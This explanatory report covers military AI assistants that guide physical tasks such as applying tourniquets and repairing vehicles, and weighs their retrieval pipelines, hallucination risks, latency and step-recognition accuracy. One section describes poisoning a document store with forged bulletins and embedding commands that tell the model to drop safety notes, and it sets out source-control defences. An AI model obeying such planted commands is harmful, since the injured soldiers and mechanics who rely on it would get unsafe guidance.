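# Military AI Assistants That Guide Physical Tasks: Reliability and Human Oversight

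## What it means for an AI to guide someone's hands

Task guidance is instruction that a machine gives a person who is doing a physical task. Armed forces are developing it for medics, mechanics and pilots, and for ordinary soldiers who must do a specialist's work because no specialist can reach them. The machine may be a phone that answers questions from a manual, a headset that uses a camera to track the work and detect mistakes, or a scanner that shows where to put a needle.

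Consider a soldier with only basic first-aid training whose comrade is bleeding heavily from the lower leg. The shooting has moved away, no medic is near, and a headset gives the soldier instructions for applying a tourniquet, a band that cuts off the blood supply to a limb. The US military's standard for treating casualties before they reach hospital is Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), and its current edition is CoTCCC's *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), from the committee that maintains it. An older skill sheet, *Massive Hemorrhage Control in TFC* (2020), breaks the task down for combat lifesavers, who are not medics but have training beyond the basic course. Together they give these steps:

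1. Expose the wound and take the tourniquet from the casualty's first-aid kit.
2. Put the band around the limb, on bare skin, 2 to 3 inches above the bleeding.
3. Pull the band tight until no slack remains, and fasten it back on itself.
4. Twist the windlass, a short rod on the band, until the bleeding stops.
5. Lock the windlass in its clip.
6. Check that the bleeding has stopped and, unless the injury is an amputation, that there is no pulse further down the limb.
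7. Wrap the rest of the band over the rod and close the safety strap.
8. Write the time on the strap and on the casualty's card.

The skill sheet allows one minute for the first four steps and three minutes for everything up to writing the time on the strap. Step 6 is the final check on whether the tourniquet works; later steps only secure and record it. If blood still flows, or the soldier still feels a pulse, CoTCCC advises tightening the tourniquet further or adding a second one beside it.

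How long a tourniquet has been on matters because a limb cannot survive long without blood. CoTCCC wants responders to replace the tourniquet with a dressing within two hours if the casualty is not in shock, someone can watch the wound, and the limb is not an amputation. After two hours, soldiers without medical training should attempt the swap only if medical personnel direct them to. After six hours, nobody should remove the tourniquet without close monitoring and access to a laboratory. Koch, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Tourniquet Reassessment and Conversion Across TCCC Tiers*, add that after a failed swap, time still counts from when the tourniquet was first applied. Responders in the field are not reassessing tourniquets, according to data from US and Ukrainian surgical teams in *Tourniquet Management Beyond the Golden Hour*. A timer with a spoken reminder would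 help them remember to reassess, without any AI.

### Why armed forces want it

In Iraq and Afghanistan, Western forces controlled the air, and helicopters could carry the wounded to surgery within the "golden hour" after injury. Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Medical Evacuations Go Airborne* that drones and air defences have made such flights largely impractical near the front in Ukraine. Ground travel is also dangerous. Medics and officers in The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* describe vehicles that can get no closer than 10 to 20 kilometres to the most forward positions. One deputy battalion commander said ground robots fail to arrive four times out of five. Since medics cannot reach the wounded, soldiers have to treat themselves and each other.

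How long the wounded typically wait is less clear. Kirichenko writes that injured soldiers are often stranded for weeks or even months. But a member of the Ukrainian Third Army Corps's tactical medicine group told Новини.LIVE, in *"Серая зона" 20 км* ("Grey zone of 20 km"), that most of the corps's wounded got out within 24 hours, or 36 at most, and that individual cases took from three days to a month. His figures come from the corps's own data for December 2025 to April 2026, so they are probably the better guide to typical waits, at least on that part of the front. Even a 24-hour wait is four times the six-hour limit for taking off a tourniquet in the field.

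This could also happen outside Ukraine. *What Kind of Bleeding Requires a Tourniquet?* (Butler, Holcomb and Dorlac, 2026) lists naval combat, fighting in cities, amphibious landings, mass casualties and rural civilian settings among situations where evacuation may be slow.

Workshops also face a shortage of trained people. An army that receives foreign vehicles faster than it can train people to repair them has the manuals but nobody who knows how to do the work. Even without foreign equipment, the workload per person is growing, as the US defence research agency DARPA argued in *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG)* (2021), the announcement of its programme on these systems. The agency wrote that mechanics must repair more types of increasingly sophisticated machines, and that medics must perform more procedures over longer periods.

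### The guidance cycle and four kinds of guidance

Guidance is a cycle. The AI gives an instruction, the person acts, someone or something observes the result, and the next instruction either moves on or corrects what went wrong. For example, the AI tells a soldier to twist the windlass on a tourniquet, the soldier twists it, and someone or something checks whether the wound is still bleeding. If it is, the AI tells the soldier to keep twisting. The cycle can fail if the instruction is wrong, the person carries it out badly, the observation is inaccurate, or the correction comes too late.

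Systems differ mostly in the third part, observation, and that depends on what the machine can perceive.

Some systems answer typed or spoken questions by searching a store of manuals or guidelines and composing a reply. Their only information about the situation comes from the question, so the user has to do all the observing. A soldier who asks how tight the band on a wounded leg should be may get a good answer, but if the soldier has described the wound wrongly, the answer will fit that description rather than the actual wound.

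Fixed step-by-step instruction presents the steps in a set order and advances when the user presses a button or asks for the next one. The device detects only that signal. Printed cards have long done much the same job. *Combat Application Tourniquet (CAT)* (2019), a US training card for all service members, uses captioned pictures to show the steps from taking the tourniquet out of its pouch to telling medical personnel what aid the casualty has had. The card has no pulse check. A device that displayed the same steps would lead the soldier from twisting the rod to locking it and writing the time, and could not detect whether blood was still getting past the band. The matching form for instructors, *Skills Assessment Checklist* (2019), includes a pulse check and a later re-check, but neither is a critical task, so a student can miss both and still pass.

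A watching assistant follows the work through a camera or other sensors and can speak up unasked. To do so it needs step recognition, the ability to infer from those signals which step the user is on and whether that step is finished. It could notice that the band sits below the wound, or that the soldier has locked the rod while blood is still flowing. It also has to account for the situation. Putting a tourniquet over the trouser leg is wrong in the calm example but right under fire, when CoTCCC tells soldiers to apply it over the uniform, and as high on the limb as possible if they cannot readily see where the blood is coming from. Some of what matters is also information no camera can capture. The soldier feels for a pulse with a fingertip, so for half of the final check even a very good watching assistant has to ask the user and trust the reply.

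Guiding someone to place an instrument requires a sensor that shows what the user cannot see, typically an ultrasound probe that images the tissue under the skin. The machine identifies a blood vessel in the image and directs the user's hand or needle toward it. Here the cycle runs continuously, and each small movement changes the image and therefore the next direction. Applying the tourniquet does not require this kind of guidance, but other treatment for the same casualty might, since CoTCCC calls for access to a vein or to the inside of a bone when a bleeding patient is in shock.

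These categories can overlap in one product, such as a headset that answers questions from a manual and also watches the work. The distinction between what each function perceives still matters, because a fluent spoken answer can sound as though the headset has seen the wound when it has only received a question about it.

### DARPA's programme on watching assistants

PTG is the clearest statement of what a military assistant that watches its user work should do. DARPA planned it in March 2021 as a four-year programme with about $40 million for outside teams, roughly six doing basic research and two building prototypes for service members. Users would wear a head-mounted camera, a microphone and an augmented reality (AR) headset, which places text or graphics over the wearer's view. DARPA expected to buy the sensors and headsets commercially, so the money was for software.

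Each prototype was to help with battlefield medicine, mechanical repair or piloting. DARPA gave the example of helping junior Air Force mechanics maintain the landing gear and brakes of an F-16 fighter. The research teams would start with cooking, because recipes, like manuals, list steps and objects, and a large set of labelled first-person cooking videos already existed.

The hard part was making the assistants general, because DARPA wanted them to handle more than a single task "or even a dozen tasks". They had to take in checklists, illustrated manuals and training videos meant for people, with little or no human help, and then match the words in them to what the camera picked up. They also had to keep track of the user, so that they would not tell someone to pick up a tool already in their hand. NYU VIDA Lab's *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance*, one participating team's contribution,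 describes tools that researchers built, including one that shortens and simplifies instructions for AR displays and another that adapts its guidance to the user's context and actions.

DARPA described three modes of dialogue between assistant and user. In the simplest, the user asks a question such as "what do I do next?" and the assistant answers based on the current state of the work. In the second, the user makes a critical mistake by skipping a step or doing it wrong, and the assistant interrupts to warn them and explain how to fix it. DARPA set numerical targets for recognizing these errors. In the third, the assistant walks a newcomer through the whole task in as much detail as their experience calls for.

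The modes require very different things of the machine helping the soldier with the tourniquet. It can wait for the soldier to ask a question before answering, but to interrupt, it has to interpret the scene on its own while the soldier's hands are busy and the casualty is losing blood.

DARPA aimed to make people both "more proficient", through fewer errors, and "more versatile", through a wider range of tasks. These aims involve different users. Dave Marra, chief executive of the smart-glasses maker Rivet, which has delivered 70 prototypes to the US Army, told Military Times that his company does not intend to turn an infantryman into a mechanic. The glasses would show trained professionals the procedure for a job they do not do every day. Marra is describing his own product, but the restriction is sensible. A mechanic who has forgotten a step has a fair chance of recognising a wrong one,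 but the newcomers whom the versatility aim is meant to help mostly do not.

### The safety problem

The person using the assistant is a weak safeguard in the cases that make armed forces want these systems. The soldier decides whether to follow the advice and performs every action, but is using the assistant because he or she does not know the task.

The hardest judgement in using a tourniquet comes before step 1, when someone must decide whether the wound needs one. Butler and colleagues list the signs of life-threatening bleeding: blood that spurts, pulses or flows steadily, blood pooling on the ground, blood-soaked clothes, bandages that keep soaking through, an amputation, or shock after earlier bleeding. Even trained people often misjudge the need for a tourniquet. Butler and colleagues report that, across several studies, between 40 and 75 per cent of tourniquets applied before patients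 reached hospital were medically unnecessary.

Now suppose the assistant's instructions come from the US State Department's *Controlling Massive Bleeding*, a course that covers the trauma kits at diplomatic posts. Its rule for someone unsure whether a tourniquet is needed is to apply one. This is defensible where a hospital is less than two hours away, since Butler and colleagues report no complications from tourniquets on journeys that short. On a front where evacuation takes a day, the same rule can lead to the loss of a limb. An experienced medic might see that the advice does not fit the place, but the soldier in the example has no way of knowing this and only about a minute to act.

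Some of the resulting harm is permanent. Butler and colleagues describe a Ukrainian casualty whose only wound was a minor fragment injury to the soft tissue of the right forearm. The tourniquet stayed on for 11.5 hours, and surgeons had to amputate the arm. But if a soldier holds back from using a tourniquet on a spurting artery, the patient may die. No default is safe for every wound, so the guidance has to be right for the particular wound being treated.

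Four terms describe the main ways a machine and its user can fail together. A missed error is a user's mistake that the system does not report, such as when a soldier places a tourniquet below the wound and the headset gives no warning. A false warning reports a mistake the user did not make, and it might lead a soldier to loosen a tourniquet that was holding. Overreliance means following wrong guidance, or failing to look for errors that the system did not report. Underreliance means ignoring or switching off correct guidance. For example, a soldier who mutes the headset after several false warnings will not hear the correct one when the tourniquet slips.

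## Where the instructions come from and how they go wrong

An assistant that tells a soldier how to treat a wound or repair a gearbox usually takes its content from documents that people wrote for other people. Software turns those documents into a short answer to the soldier's question. The soldier gets only the answer, and an error in it is usually worded as confidently as the rest.

It would be simpler to put the question straight to a language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned from a huge body of earlier text, but the answer may be made up. CGI (2025), an IT company, gives an example in slides about an assistant for ships' engine crews. A user asks what an error means, and the model suggests a problem with an internet router. According to CGI, the model has too little information about the field but has to produce an answer, so it generates a made-up one, which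 engineers call a hallucination.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents and gives the relevant passages to the language model along with the question. In a 2025 paper that Air University summarises, Captain Jonathan Nicholson argued that retrieval lets a military system take in new documents without costly retraining.

A manual becomes an instruction in roughly four steps:

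1. People select the manuals or guidelines, and software cuts them into passages, perhaps a paragraph or a page long.
2. The user asks a question, and software retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model composes an answer from the question and those passages.
4. The system puts the answer into a sequence of steps and shows it on a screen or reads it aloud.

Retrieval depends on a measure of closeness. In the common method, a separate model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same to the question. The software then scores each passage by cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a passage vector p is

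cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The score approaches 1 as the angle between the two vectors approaches zero, and the software passes the highest-scoring passages to the language model. Because the score measures similarity in subject and wording, not accuracy, an obsolete tourniquet instruction can score as high as the current one.

### Faults in the documents

NeoLens is a repair assistant that Ukrainian mechanics use for foreign vehicles. Its makers began with US manuals for the Humvee, which come in separate levels for operators, mechanics and repair depots. Co-founder Ostap Korkuna told Liuksikov, in *AI Assistant for the Military* (2026), that some of their information was incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. The company filled gaps with videos by Ihor Simutin, a Ukrainian Humvee specialist, on running the vehicle in combat conditions that the manuals do not cover.

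The US Army's own manuals have the same problem. *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) describes Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), a tool that an Army team showed to an armoured brigade's mechanics at Fort Irwin, California, around the start of June 2026. Chmielewski expects it to help the Army find errors that have survived in technical manuals for decades. He also writes that human oversight keeps the tool "100 percent accurate". AIAM draws its answers from those manuals, so both statements can be true only if "accurate" means that the answers match the manual, but a mechanic needs answers that are correct for the machine.

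Medical documents can also contain good advice that has since gone out of date or that applies only in some places. A store that held both the 2019 US training card and the 2026 CoTCCC guidelines would contain one tourniquet procedure without a pulse check and one with it. Adding the State Department course would bring in its rule to apply a tourniquet whenever in doubt, which suits only short journeys to hospital. Somebody has to remove the old card and label the course with the conditions it assumes, because the retrieval software will not do this by itself.

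Translation also introduces errors. Volodymyr Hera of NeoLens told Liuksikov that the manuals for the M109 howitzer fill four or five volumes of about 1,000 pages each, and that some sentences are almost entirely acronyms. He warned that an ordinary translation program might turn "crankshaft journal", the part of the shaft that turns inside a bearing, into "cervix". A mechanic would spot that mistake at once, but a mistranslation that names the wrong real part is more dangerous because nothing about it looks odd.

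Translators of TCCC material can check their work with the people who own the text. In *About project*, the consortium of Ukrainian and American-Ukrainian bodies that runs a tactical medicine website in Ukraine describes translating the US material in coordination with CoTCCC and the US military's Joint Trauma System. An assistant that translates passages while composing an answer skips that check unless its makers add one.

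### The right words for the wrong machine

An instruction from a correct manual can still be bad if the manual is for a different version of the equipment. NeoLens and the Ukrainian manufacturer Roboneers offer an assistant for the Shablya, a remotely operated gun turret, which they announced on 23 February, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine’s War Bots Get an AI Brain to Fix Themselves*. One version of the turret has a heavy machine gun and another has an automatic grenade launcher. dev.ua's *Ukrainian Shablya combat turrets receive AI assistant for on-site diagnostics and maintenance* lists reference material for both weapons in the same service. Text about the two versions is likely to share much of its vocabulary, so a search that works by similarity may confuse them.

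Users often specify the wrong variant without meaning to. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ILSC transforms in contact to support the Army* sets out an early concept for AIAM in which a soldier whose generator will not start describes the symptoms and gives the equipment's general name. If two models share that name but have different fuel valves, the answer may be for the wrong model.

A better approach is to identify the equipment from a plate attached to it. At Fort Irwin, soldiers using AIAM took the equipment's details from the vehicle's data plate. Roboneers fixes aluminium plates with QR codes to its ground robots, and scanning the code opens NeoLens. A plate costs almost nothing and probably prevents more wrong-variant errors than a better search would, but it does not show whether a repair crew has since fitted a part from another model.

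Hera counts it as a strength that NeoLens can interpret questions that use the wrong terms, so a newly mobilised soldier does not need a trained mechanic's vocabulary. This helps, but interpreting a vague question means guessing what the user meant, and the soldier may never learn that the software guessed. Where two readings lead to different repairs, the assistant should ask which one applies.

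A wounded person has no data plate to show which instructions apply. CoTCCC's current guidelines place a tourniquet on bare skin in calm conditions and over the uniform under fire. If a soldier asks only "where does the tourniquet go?", the search has no basis for choosing between them, because the soldier hasn't said whether anyone is shooting.

### Dropped warnings, wrong order and invented steps

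Even when the search finds the right passage, the language model can introduce an error by shortening it. CoTCCC's advice to replace a tourniquet with a dressing within two hours applies only under certain conditions, one of which is that the casualty is not in shock. An answer shortened to fit a small screen might include the time limit but omit the condition about shock. A warning can also be lost earlier, when software splits a manual into passages and puts the warning at the end of one passage and the step it applies to at the start of the next. The search then retrieves only the step, so the model never receives the warning.

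Order matters most when the answer draws on several passages. Each may list its own steps correctly, but nothing in the text may show how to combine the lists. For example, the assistant might tell a soldier to wrap a tourniquet's spare band and close its safety strap before checking for a pulse. Every step belongs in the procedure, but if the soldier then finds that blood is still getting through, they must undo the strap to tighten the rod.

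The model can also invent a step, or a detail within one. If the retrieved passages explain how to refit a wheel hub but omit how tight the bolts should be, the model may supply a figure typical of hubs in general. Retrieval makes this less likely by giving the model relevant text to work from, but it can still happen because the model generates every word of the answer.

Published accounts of these systems tend to report speed before accuracy. Maas, Smit and Linden, from CGI and the Royal Netherlands Navy, built the engine-room assistant with retrieval and carefully worded instructions to the model. They report significant savings in time and resources for engine operators in early results. Their design also includes a framework for evaluating answers, which matters because the crews who would use the assistant at sea are, according to CGI, relatively inexperienced, and the experienced staff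 are ashore.

### Field Care GPT

Experts have judged one medical system, Field Care GPT, answer by answer. Its co-inventor Nam Tran presented the University of Pittsburgh chatbot in August 2026. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) describes software that runs on a high-performance laptop with no internet connection and draws on 29 selected military medical documents. Tran writes that the team trained the system only on its chosen sources. But a language model needs far more text than 29 documents to produce fluent English, so the underlying model almost certainly also retains material from earlier general training.

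In the pilot, the chatbot answered 14 questions on injuries such as penetrating wounds, burns, smoke inhalation and crushing. Six expert referees marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable. On average they accepted 95.2 per cent of the answers, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points between referees.

If all six referees judged all 14 answers, they gave 84 verdicts, and an average of 95.2 per cent means 80 acceptances and four rejections. The standard deviation of 7.4 is then possible only if two referees rejected two answers each and the other four accepted everything. The result therefore includes disagreement between experts, since two saw problems in answers that the other four accepted.

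The reasons Tran lists are mild. Referees recommended rewording two answers and thought the order could be better. He reports no answer that would have killed someone. Still, it is strange to count order as a minor flaw in trauma care, where a responder who treats a burn before a spurting artery may lose the patient. Tran does not specify what was out of place.

The pilot's referees judged written answers, so the result does not show whether a frightened person could follow them, and a test of 14 questions could easily miss a rare but dangerous answer. Tran's team has begun a formal study with 200 prompts. It also ran the chatbot alongside two first-aid courses for law-enforcement officers in California, one of them on treating police dogs. Tran reports 100 per cent accuracy on the dog topics and no inappropriate answers on the other course, but does not say how many questions were asked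 in either.

The people who asked for the system wanted what Tran calls a "90% solution", and he notes that the pilot exceeded that. If each answer has an independent 90 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that ten in a row are all acceptable is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. At 95.2 per cent, it is about 61 per cent. Many of the unacceptable answers may need only a change of wording, as in the pilot, but accuracy per answer understates the risk when a soldier spends a day caring for a casualty awaiting evacuation and asks more than one question.

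### Is 48 seconds fast enough?

Field Care GPT took 48.2 seconds on average to answer, with a standard deviation of 20.5 seconds. Tran's demonstration took 68 seconds, though he reports that every answer on the first California course arrived within 60 seconds.

The average wait of 48 seconds is too slow for a heavy bleed. Euromaidan Press' *Modern battlefield trauma is more severe than ever as Russian weapons evolve* reports that a wounded soldier has almost no chance of survival if the bleeding isn't stopped within three minutes. That is a rough figure for the worst wounds, but the average wait would use up more than a quarter of that time. The combat lifesavers' skill sheet allows one minute to apply and tighten the tourniquet, so a 48-second wait would leave 12 seconds. Tran measured only the time from prompt to response, so typing the question and reading the answer would take additional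 time.

The soldier should therefore know the tourniquet steps by heart, or have them on a card or a screen that displays prewritten text immediately. The chatbot suits the less urgent questions that follow. Someone deciding at the 90-minute mark whether to replace the tourniquet with a dressing has time to wait a minute for a good answer, and this is the kind of decision a soldier with basic training is least likely to remember how to make.

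The AIAM team has drawn a similar conclusion about repairs. Normally a soldier works through the problem with the tool first, and a human specialist takes over remotely if that fails. Chmielewski describes a feature in development, called Battleshort, that skips the AI in combat and sends the problem straight to the specialist. Reaching the specialist requires a working connection, which a unit under jamming may not have.

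### Can NeoLens invent a repair?

About 1,700 people in Ukraine were using NeoLens by April 2026. Korkuna claims that the assistant takes information only from a store of approved documents, so it tells the user when it lacks an answer and "won't make anything up."

In the same interview, Korkuna says that a manufacturer adding its equipment need not write instructions for every procedure, because the AI can work them out from information about how the device functions and is built. He hopes that technical documentation alone will eventually be enough to generate any repair instruction, and that handwritten manuals could disappear. UNITED24 Media's *Stanford AI Tool Keeps Ukraine’s War Machines Running Under Fire* reports that the platform offers alternative repair methods when standard procedures fail.

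These statements conflict unless "making things up" has a narrow meaning. Suppose an approved diagram shows a pump behind a bracket with four bolts. The assistant could tell the mechanic to undo the bolts, lift off the bracket and pull out the pump. Every fact in that answer has an approved source, but the procedure does not. A parts diagram would not normally include a warning to drain the line, so if the pump's hose is still under pressure, the mechanic may get hot fluid in the face. Nobody has tried the assistant's procedure on a real machine, as someone would have done for a good manual.

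Restricting the sources prevents the model from bringing in outside facts. It does not prevent the model from composing new procedures, which NeoLens offers as a feature. Some of these may be excellent, and a crew with a broken vehicle under fire might reasonably prefer an untested repair to none. But the mechanic needs to know whether a procedure came from the sources or the model composed it, so the assistant should label composed procedures as such.

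The founders' evidence for their claim is thin. Hera describes a user who tried to trick the assistant for the Kozak armoured vehicle by asking how to repair a Volkswagen Passat, and it replied that it had no instructions for one. This case is easy because the store contains nothing about the car. A harder test would be to ask for a bolt setting that is missing from an otherwise complete Kozak manual. Korkuna also says that the assistant will present both options where documents contradict each other, which is honest but leaves the decision to a user who asked because he did not know the answer.

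The performance figures also come from the company. UNITED24 Media repeats its claims of more than 200 pieces of equipment restored, 99 per cent of common issues solved and troubleshooting up to 24 times faster, but doesn't explain which issues count as common or who checked the repairs. The article also quotes Simutin, as commander of a repair unit, saying that NeoLens saves hours of work. He is well placed to judge, but he is not independent, because he supplied the videos that the assistant uses.

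A chatbot can avoid inventing procedures by delivering only prewritten text. *Building a tactical medical chatbot for conflict and low-resource settings* (Hassan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes TacMed, which the charity Health Tech Without Borders deployed for frontline responders. Hassan and colleagues built it on a low-code platform, which requires little programming, and took its content from established trauma protocols. They list AI integration as future work, so the chatbot they tested was probably delivering prepared text. Over 90 days, 503 users exchanged 32,000 messages with it, and use peaked in early July and then fell. They call accuracy a critical challenge, but the results in their abstract are counts of users and messages, which don't show whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

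### Working without a connection

Armed forces want these assistants to work offline because jamming cuts connections and because, as Tran points out, an enemy can locate a radio or phone by its signal. Someone applying a tourniquet could give away their position by asking an online assistant for help.

Running offline requires a smaller model or a heavier device. Field Care GPT runs its model on a powerful laptop, which somebody has to carry and charge. NeoLens is moving to phones. Korkuna says its offline model is slightly smaller and gives narrower answers, which may be acceptable for common faults, but he gives no figures comparing the two versions. Results from the online version would not carry over to the offline one, because changing the model can change every answer.

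Accounts of what NeoLens can do offline also differ. UNITED24 Media calls it fully functional without a connection. dev.ua reports that the turret assistant needs a network and that a full offline mode is to come in a mobile app. Korkuna told Liuksikov in April 2026 that all Ukrainian users were on the web version and that the mobile app was still a demonstration. His account is the most direct, so a mechanic at the front in April should have expected to need a connection. Answering within 5 to 10 seconds without the internet was also still a target for Korkuna.

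An offline phone also can't update its documents. If CoTCCC changes its advice or a manufacturer corrects a manual, a phone that has been out of contact for a month still holds the old text. The assistant should therefore show the date of the documents next to the answer.

Tran sketches a compromise in which a laptop or server runs the chatbot and soldiers reach it from their own devices over a mobile ad hoc network, whose radios connect directly to one another. Each soldier would carry less, and one person could update the documents for everyone. But the radios would be transmitting again, and each soldier's access would depend on a link to a machine that someone else might carry out of range.

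### When someone corrupts the source

An enemy or a disgruntled insider could also alter a document on purpose. Because retrieval lets a system take in new text without retraining, anyone who can add text to the document store can change what users hear. A forged bulletin might give the wrong time limit for a tourniquet, and wording it like a typical question would help it rank high in the search. Text can also contain commands aimed at the language model, such as an order to leave out safety notes. The model may follow these commands because it cannot reliably distinguish material to quote from instructions to obey.

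User submissions are valuable, but they are also the easiest way for errors to enter the instructions. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* reports that the Army's prototype Victor combines a discussion forum for soldiers with a chatbot, VictorBot, which composes answers from their posts and cites the threads it used. Soldiers in the field learn things that no manual contains, and Victor could spread both those lessons and mistaken ones from one brigade to another. If ten people post the same wrong fix, the chatbot may find ten threads that support it.

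The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, presents the citations as a way to reduce errors. They let a careful reader trace an answer to its source and question it, but they are less useful to someone with both hands on a wound, and an answer that accurately cites a bad post is still bad advice. Analysts in NDTV's *US Army Tests AI Chatbot To Guide Soldiers On Battlefield Decisions* warn that military chatbots may give misleading or overconfident answers, and a list of sources could well make such answers more persuasive.

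NeoLens has a stricter rule. Korkuna says the company may analyse conversations to improve its answers but forbids training on incorrect data. The rule is sound as far as it goes, but someone must first work out which data are incorrect. Simutin's videos suggest a workable approach, in which a named expert adds experience from the field to the store and is answerable for it. AIAM's developers take another approach, using a language model to rank the problems that users flag, including errors in the manuals, so that the Army can correct the manuals. Someone examines a soldier's report before it changes the manual, so it does not go straight into another soldier's instructions.

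Such measures are called source control. A responsible person approves each document before it enters the store, and the system records its edition, its origin, and the equipment or setting it covers. A digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone changes the file, exposes tampering after approval. New editions replace old ones, and the system records which passages it used for each answer, so that when a passage proves false, the operators can find out who received answers based on it.

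These measures would stop a forged bulletin and catch an obsolete card. The Humvee manuals would still have passed, despite their inaccuracies, because they were genuine, current and official. A signature proves only that nobody has altered the page since it was signed, so a mechanic with the part in hand may still be the first to discover that the page is wrong.

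## How the system recognises steps and mistakes

A watching assistant recognises steps and mistakes in stages, and an error at one stage usually spoils the later ones.

### From video to a warning

The software first detects hands and objects in each frame, using an object detector trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around items and named them. In a new frame, the detector draws its own boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. For the tourniquet, the boxes might surround the band, the windlass, the casualty's leg and the soldier's hands. In *EgoMAGIC*, VanVoorst, Walczak and colleagues (2026) released field-medicine videos from DARPA's PTG programme with 1.95 million labelled boxes, covering 124 kinds of object.

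A single frame is rarely enough to tell which step is under way, because a hand on the windlass looks much the same before, during and after the twisting. The software therefore combines evidence over time. One EgoMAGIC model is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of earlier video and updates it as new frames arrive. Its inputs include the movement in a short stretch of video, the appearance of the whole scene and the detected objects.

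The model uses this evidence to score every step in the procedure, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If "twist the windlass" has a probability of 0.7 and "lock the windlass" has 0.2, the assistant treats twisting as the current step.

The system then checks that step against the permitted order. TIM, an assistant that New York University built for PTG, can do this with a dependency graph, a map of which steps must come before which. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (McGowan, Rulff and colleagues, 2025) explains that each link in the graph is a condition that objects must meet before the next step can begin, such as a tortilla having nut butter on it. For a tourniquet, the band would have to be fastened before the soldier twists the rod, so a soldier who twists it too early has skipped a step or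 changed the order.

Finally, the assistant decides whether to warn the user. *ARGUS* (Castelo, Rulff and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of TIM that decided on every frame whether the user had made an error and whether the step was complete. The headset sent up to 7.5 frames a second, so warning the user about every doubtful frame would have produced too many warnings. An assistant therefore needs a threshold for how much evidence justifies a warning. Raising the threshold reduces false warnings but makes the assistant miss more errors.

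Knowledge of the usual order makes step recognition more reliable, but it can also hide mistakes. Another EgoMAGIC model lowers a step's score when the step seems out of place:

adjusted score = raw score − α × (earlier steps not yet done + later steps already done)

Here α is a fixed penalty. Suppose it is 2, and a soldier who has fastened the band locks the windlass without twisting it. From the video, the model gives "lock" a raw score of 3 and "twist" a raw score of 1.5. Because the earlier twisting step is missing, the score for "lock" falls to 1 and the model picks "twist". The output no longer shows the soldier's mistake, so the assistant can't warn about it. The penalty makes sense for labelling videos of people who mostly follow the steps properly, but an assistant that has to catch steps done out of order should also keep the raw scores.

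### Skipped, misordered and badly performed steps

A skipped step leaves nothing in the video to detect, so the assistant can infer the omission only when the user starts a later step. For example, a soldier who has not felt for a pulse may still be about to, but closing the safety strap suggests that they skipped the check. Even then, they may have done it out of view. A missing step may also be normal, since at least two of the eight tourniquet steps in EgoMAGIC are absent from some of the videos.

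To recognise a misordered step, the assistant has to know which orders are acceptable. *RegulAR*, an AR assistant from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, guides users through everyday tasks (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It allows an action if the user has not already done it and has completed every step it depends on. The researchers compared it with a baseline that had the same written instructions but no dependency graph. The baseline often mistook harmless changes of order for skipped steps. For example, it would ask a candle maker to melt the wax first when securing the wick was an equally good start.

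Badly performed steps are the hardest to detect, because the right action happens at the right time and only the result is wrong. Training data often label only the action. *An Egocentric Life-Saving Interventional Procedure Dataset* (2026) uses labels such as "make incision", which apply to both good and bad incisions. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, also includes measures of how well people performed each action.

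Pressure matters most with a tourniquet, and a camera does not measure it. A band that closes the artery can look the same as one that is slightly too loose. Video offers clues, such as how many times the soldier turned the rod, how far the band sinks into the leg and whether blood is still flowing. But the number of turns needed depends on how much slack the soldier left in the band, and clothing hides the skin.

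Depth is a similar problem. To pack a wound, a responder pushes gauze down to the bleeding vessel. A camera above the wound can show gauze going in, but not whether it has reached the vessel. In needle decompression, which releases trapped air from the chest, the needle's tip is out of sight as soon as it passes through the skin.

Sensors in the equipment can reduce this guesswork. In their study of copilots, McGowan and colleagues identified errors from a mission computer's log of the required actions instead of inferring them from video. A pressure sensor under the band could do the same for a tourniquet, though it would be one more part to supply and keep charged.

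### How well models recognise steps

Three measures appear throughout this research. Precision is the share of a system's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real events that it reports. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. In EgoMAGIC's test of ventilating a patient with a bag and mask, the recurrent network had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.28. Every step it reported had happened, but it missed most of the steps that occurred, so its F1 was only 0.44.

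A model that does well on that test, where the events are steps, may still do poorly on a test of error recognition, where the events are mistakes.

EgoMAGIC contains 3,355 videos of 50 tasks. Trained TCCC instructors recorded 2,735 of them with helmet cameras, using manikins and volunteers in eight locations. Non-professionals recorded the other 620 in a laboratory with a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's AR headset. For the test, VanVoorst and colleagues made five new recordings of each of eight tasks. In four of the five, the person worked as an experienced responder would, and in the fifth, the person hesitated and stopped on purpose to challenge the software.

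A model got credit for a step only if it also got the timing roughly right. The time shared by the predicted and real intervals, divided by the total time they cover together, had to be at least 0.5. If a soldier twists the rod from second 10 to second 14 and the model predicts seconds 12 to 16, the intervals share two seconds out of six, or 0.33. The prediction therefore counts as a false detection, and the real step counts as missed.

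A transformer, a model that weighs different parts of the video against one another, had the best precision on the tourniquet, with 0.50 for precision and 0.27 for recall. Those scores would result from a test of 37 steps in which it found 10 and made 10 false reports. The recurrent network scored 0.42 for precision and 0.22 for recall, and the model with the order penalty scored 0.31 and 0.34. For wound packing, the transformer and the recurrent network both scored 0.91 for precision and 0.67 for recall.

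VanVoorst and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Packing has three steps, and in the longest one the main object hardly changes appearance. A tourniquet is a nylon strap that stays in use through all eight steps and keeps changing shape. When it forms a loop, the centre of its bounding box is mostly background. The steps are also short, at four seconds on average, and some overlap. The good score for packing shows only that the models recognised someone packing a wound, not whether the gauze went deep enough.

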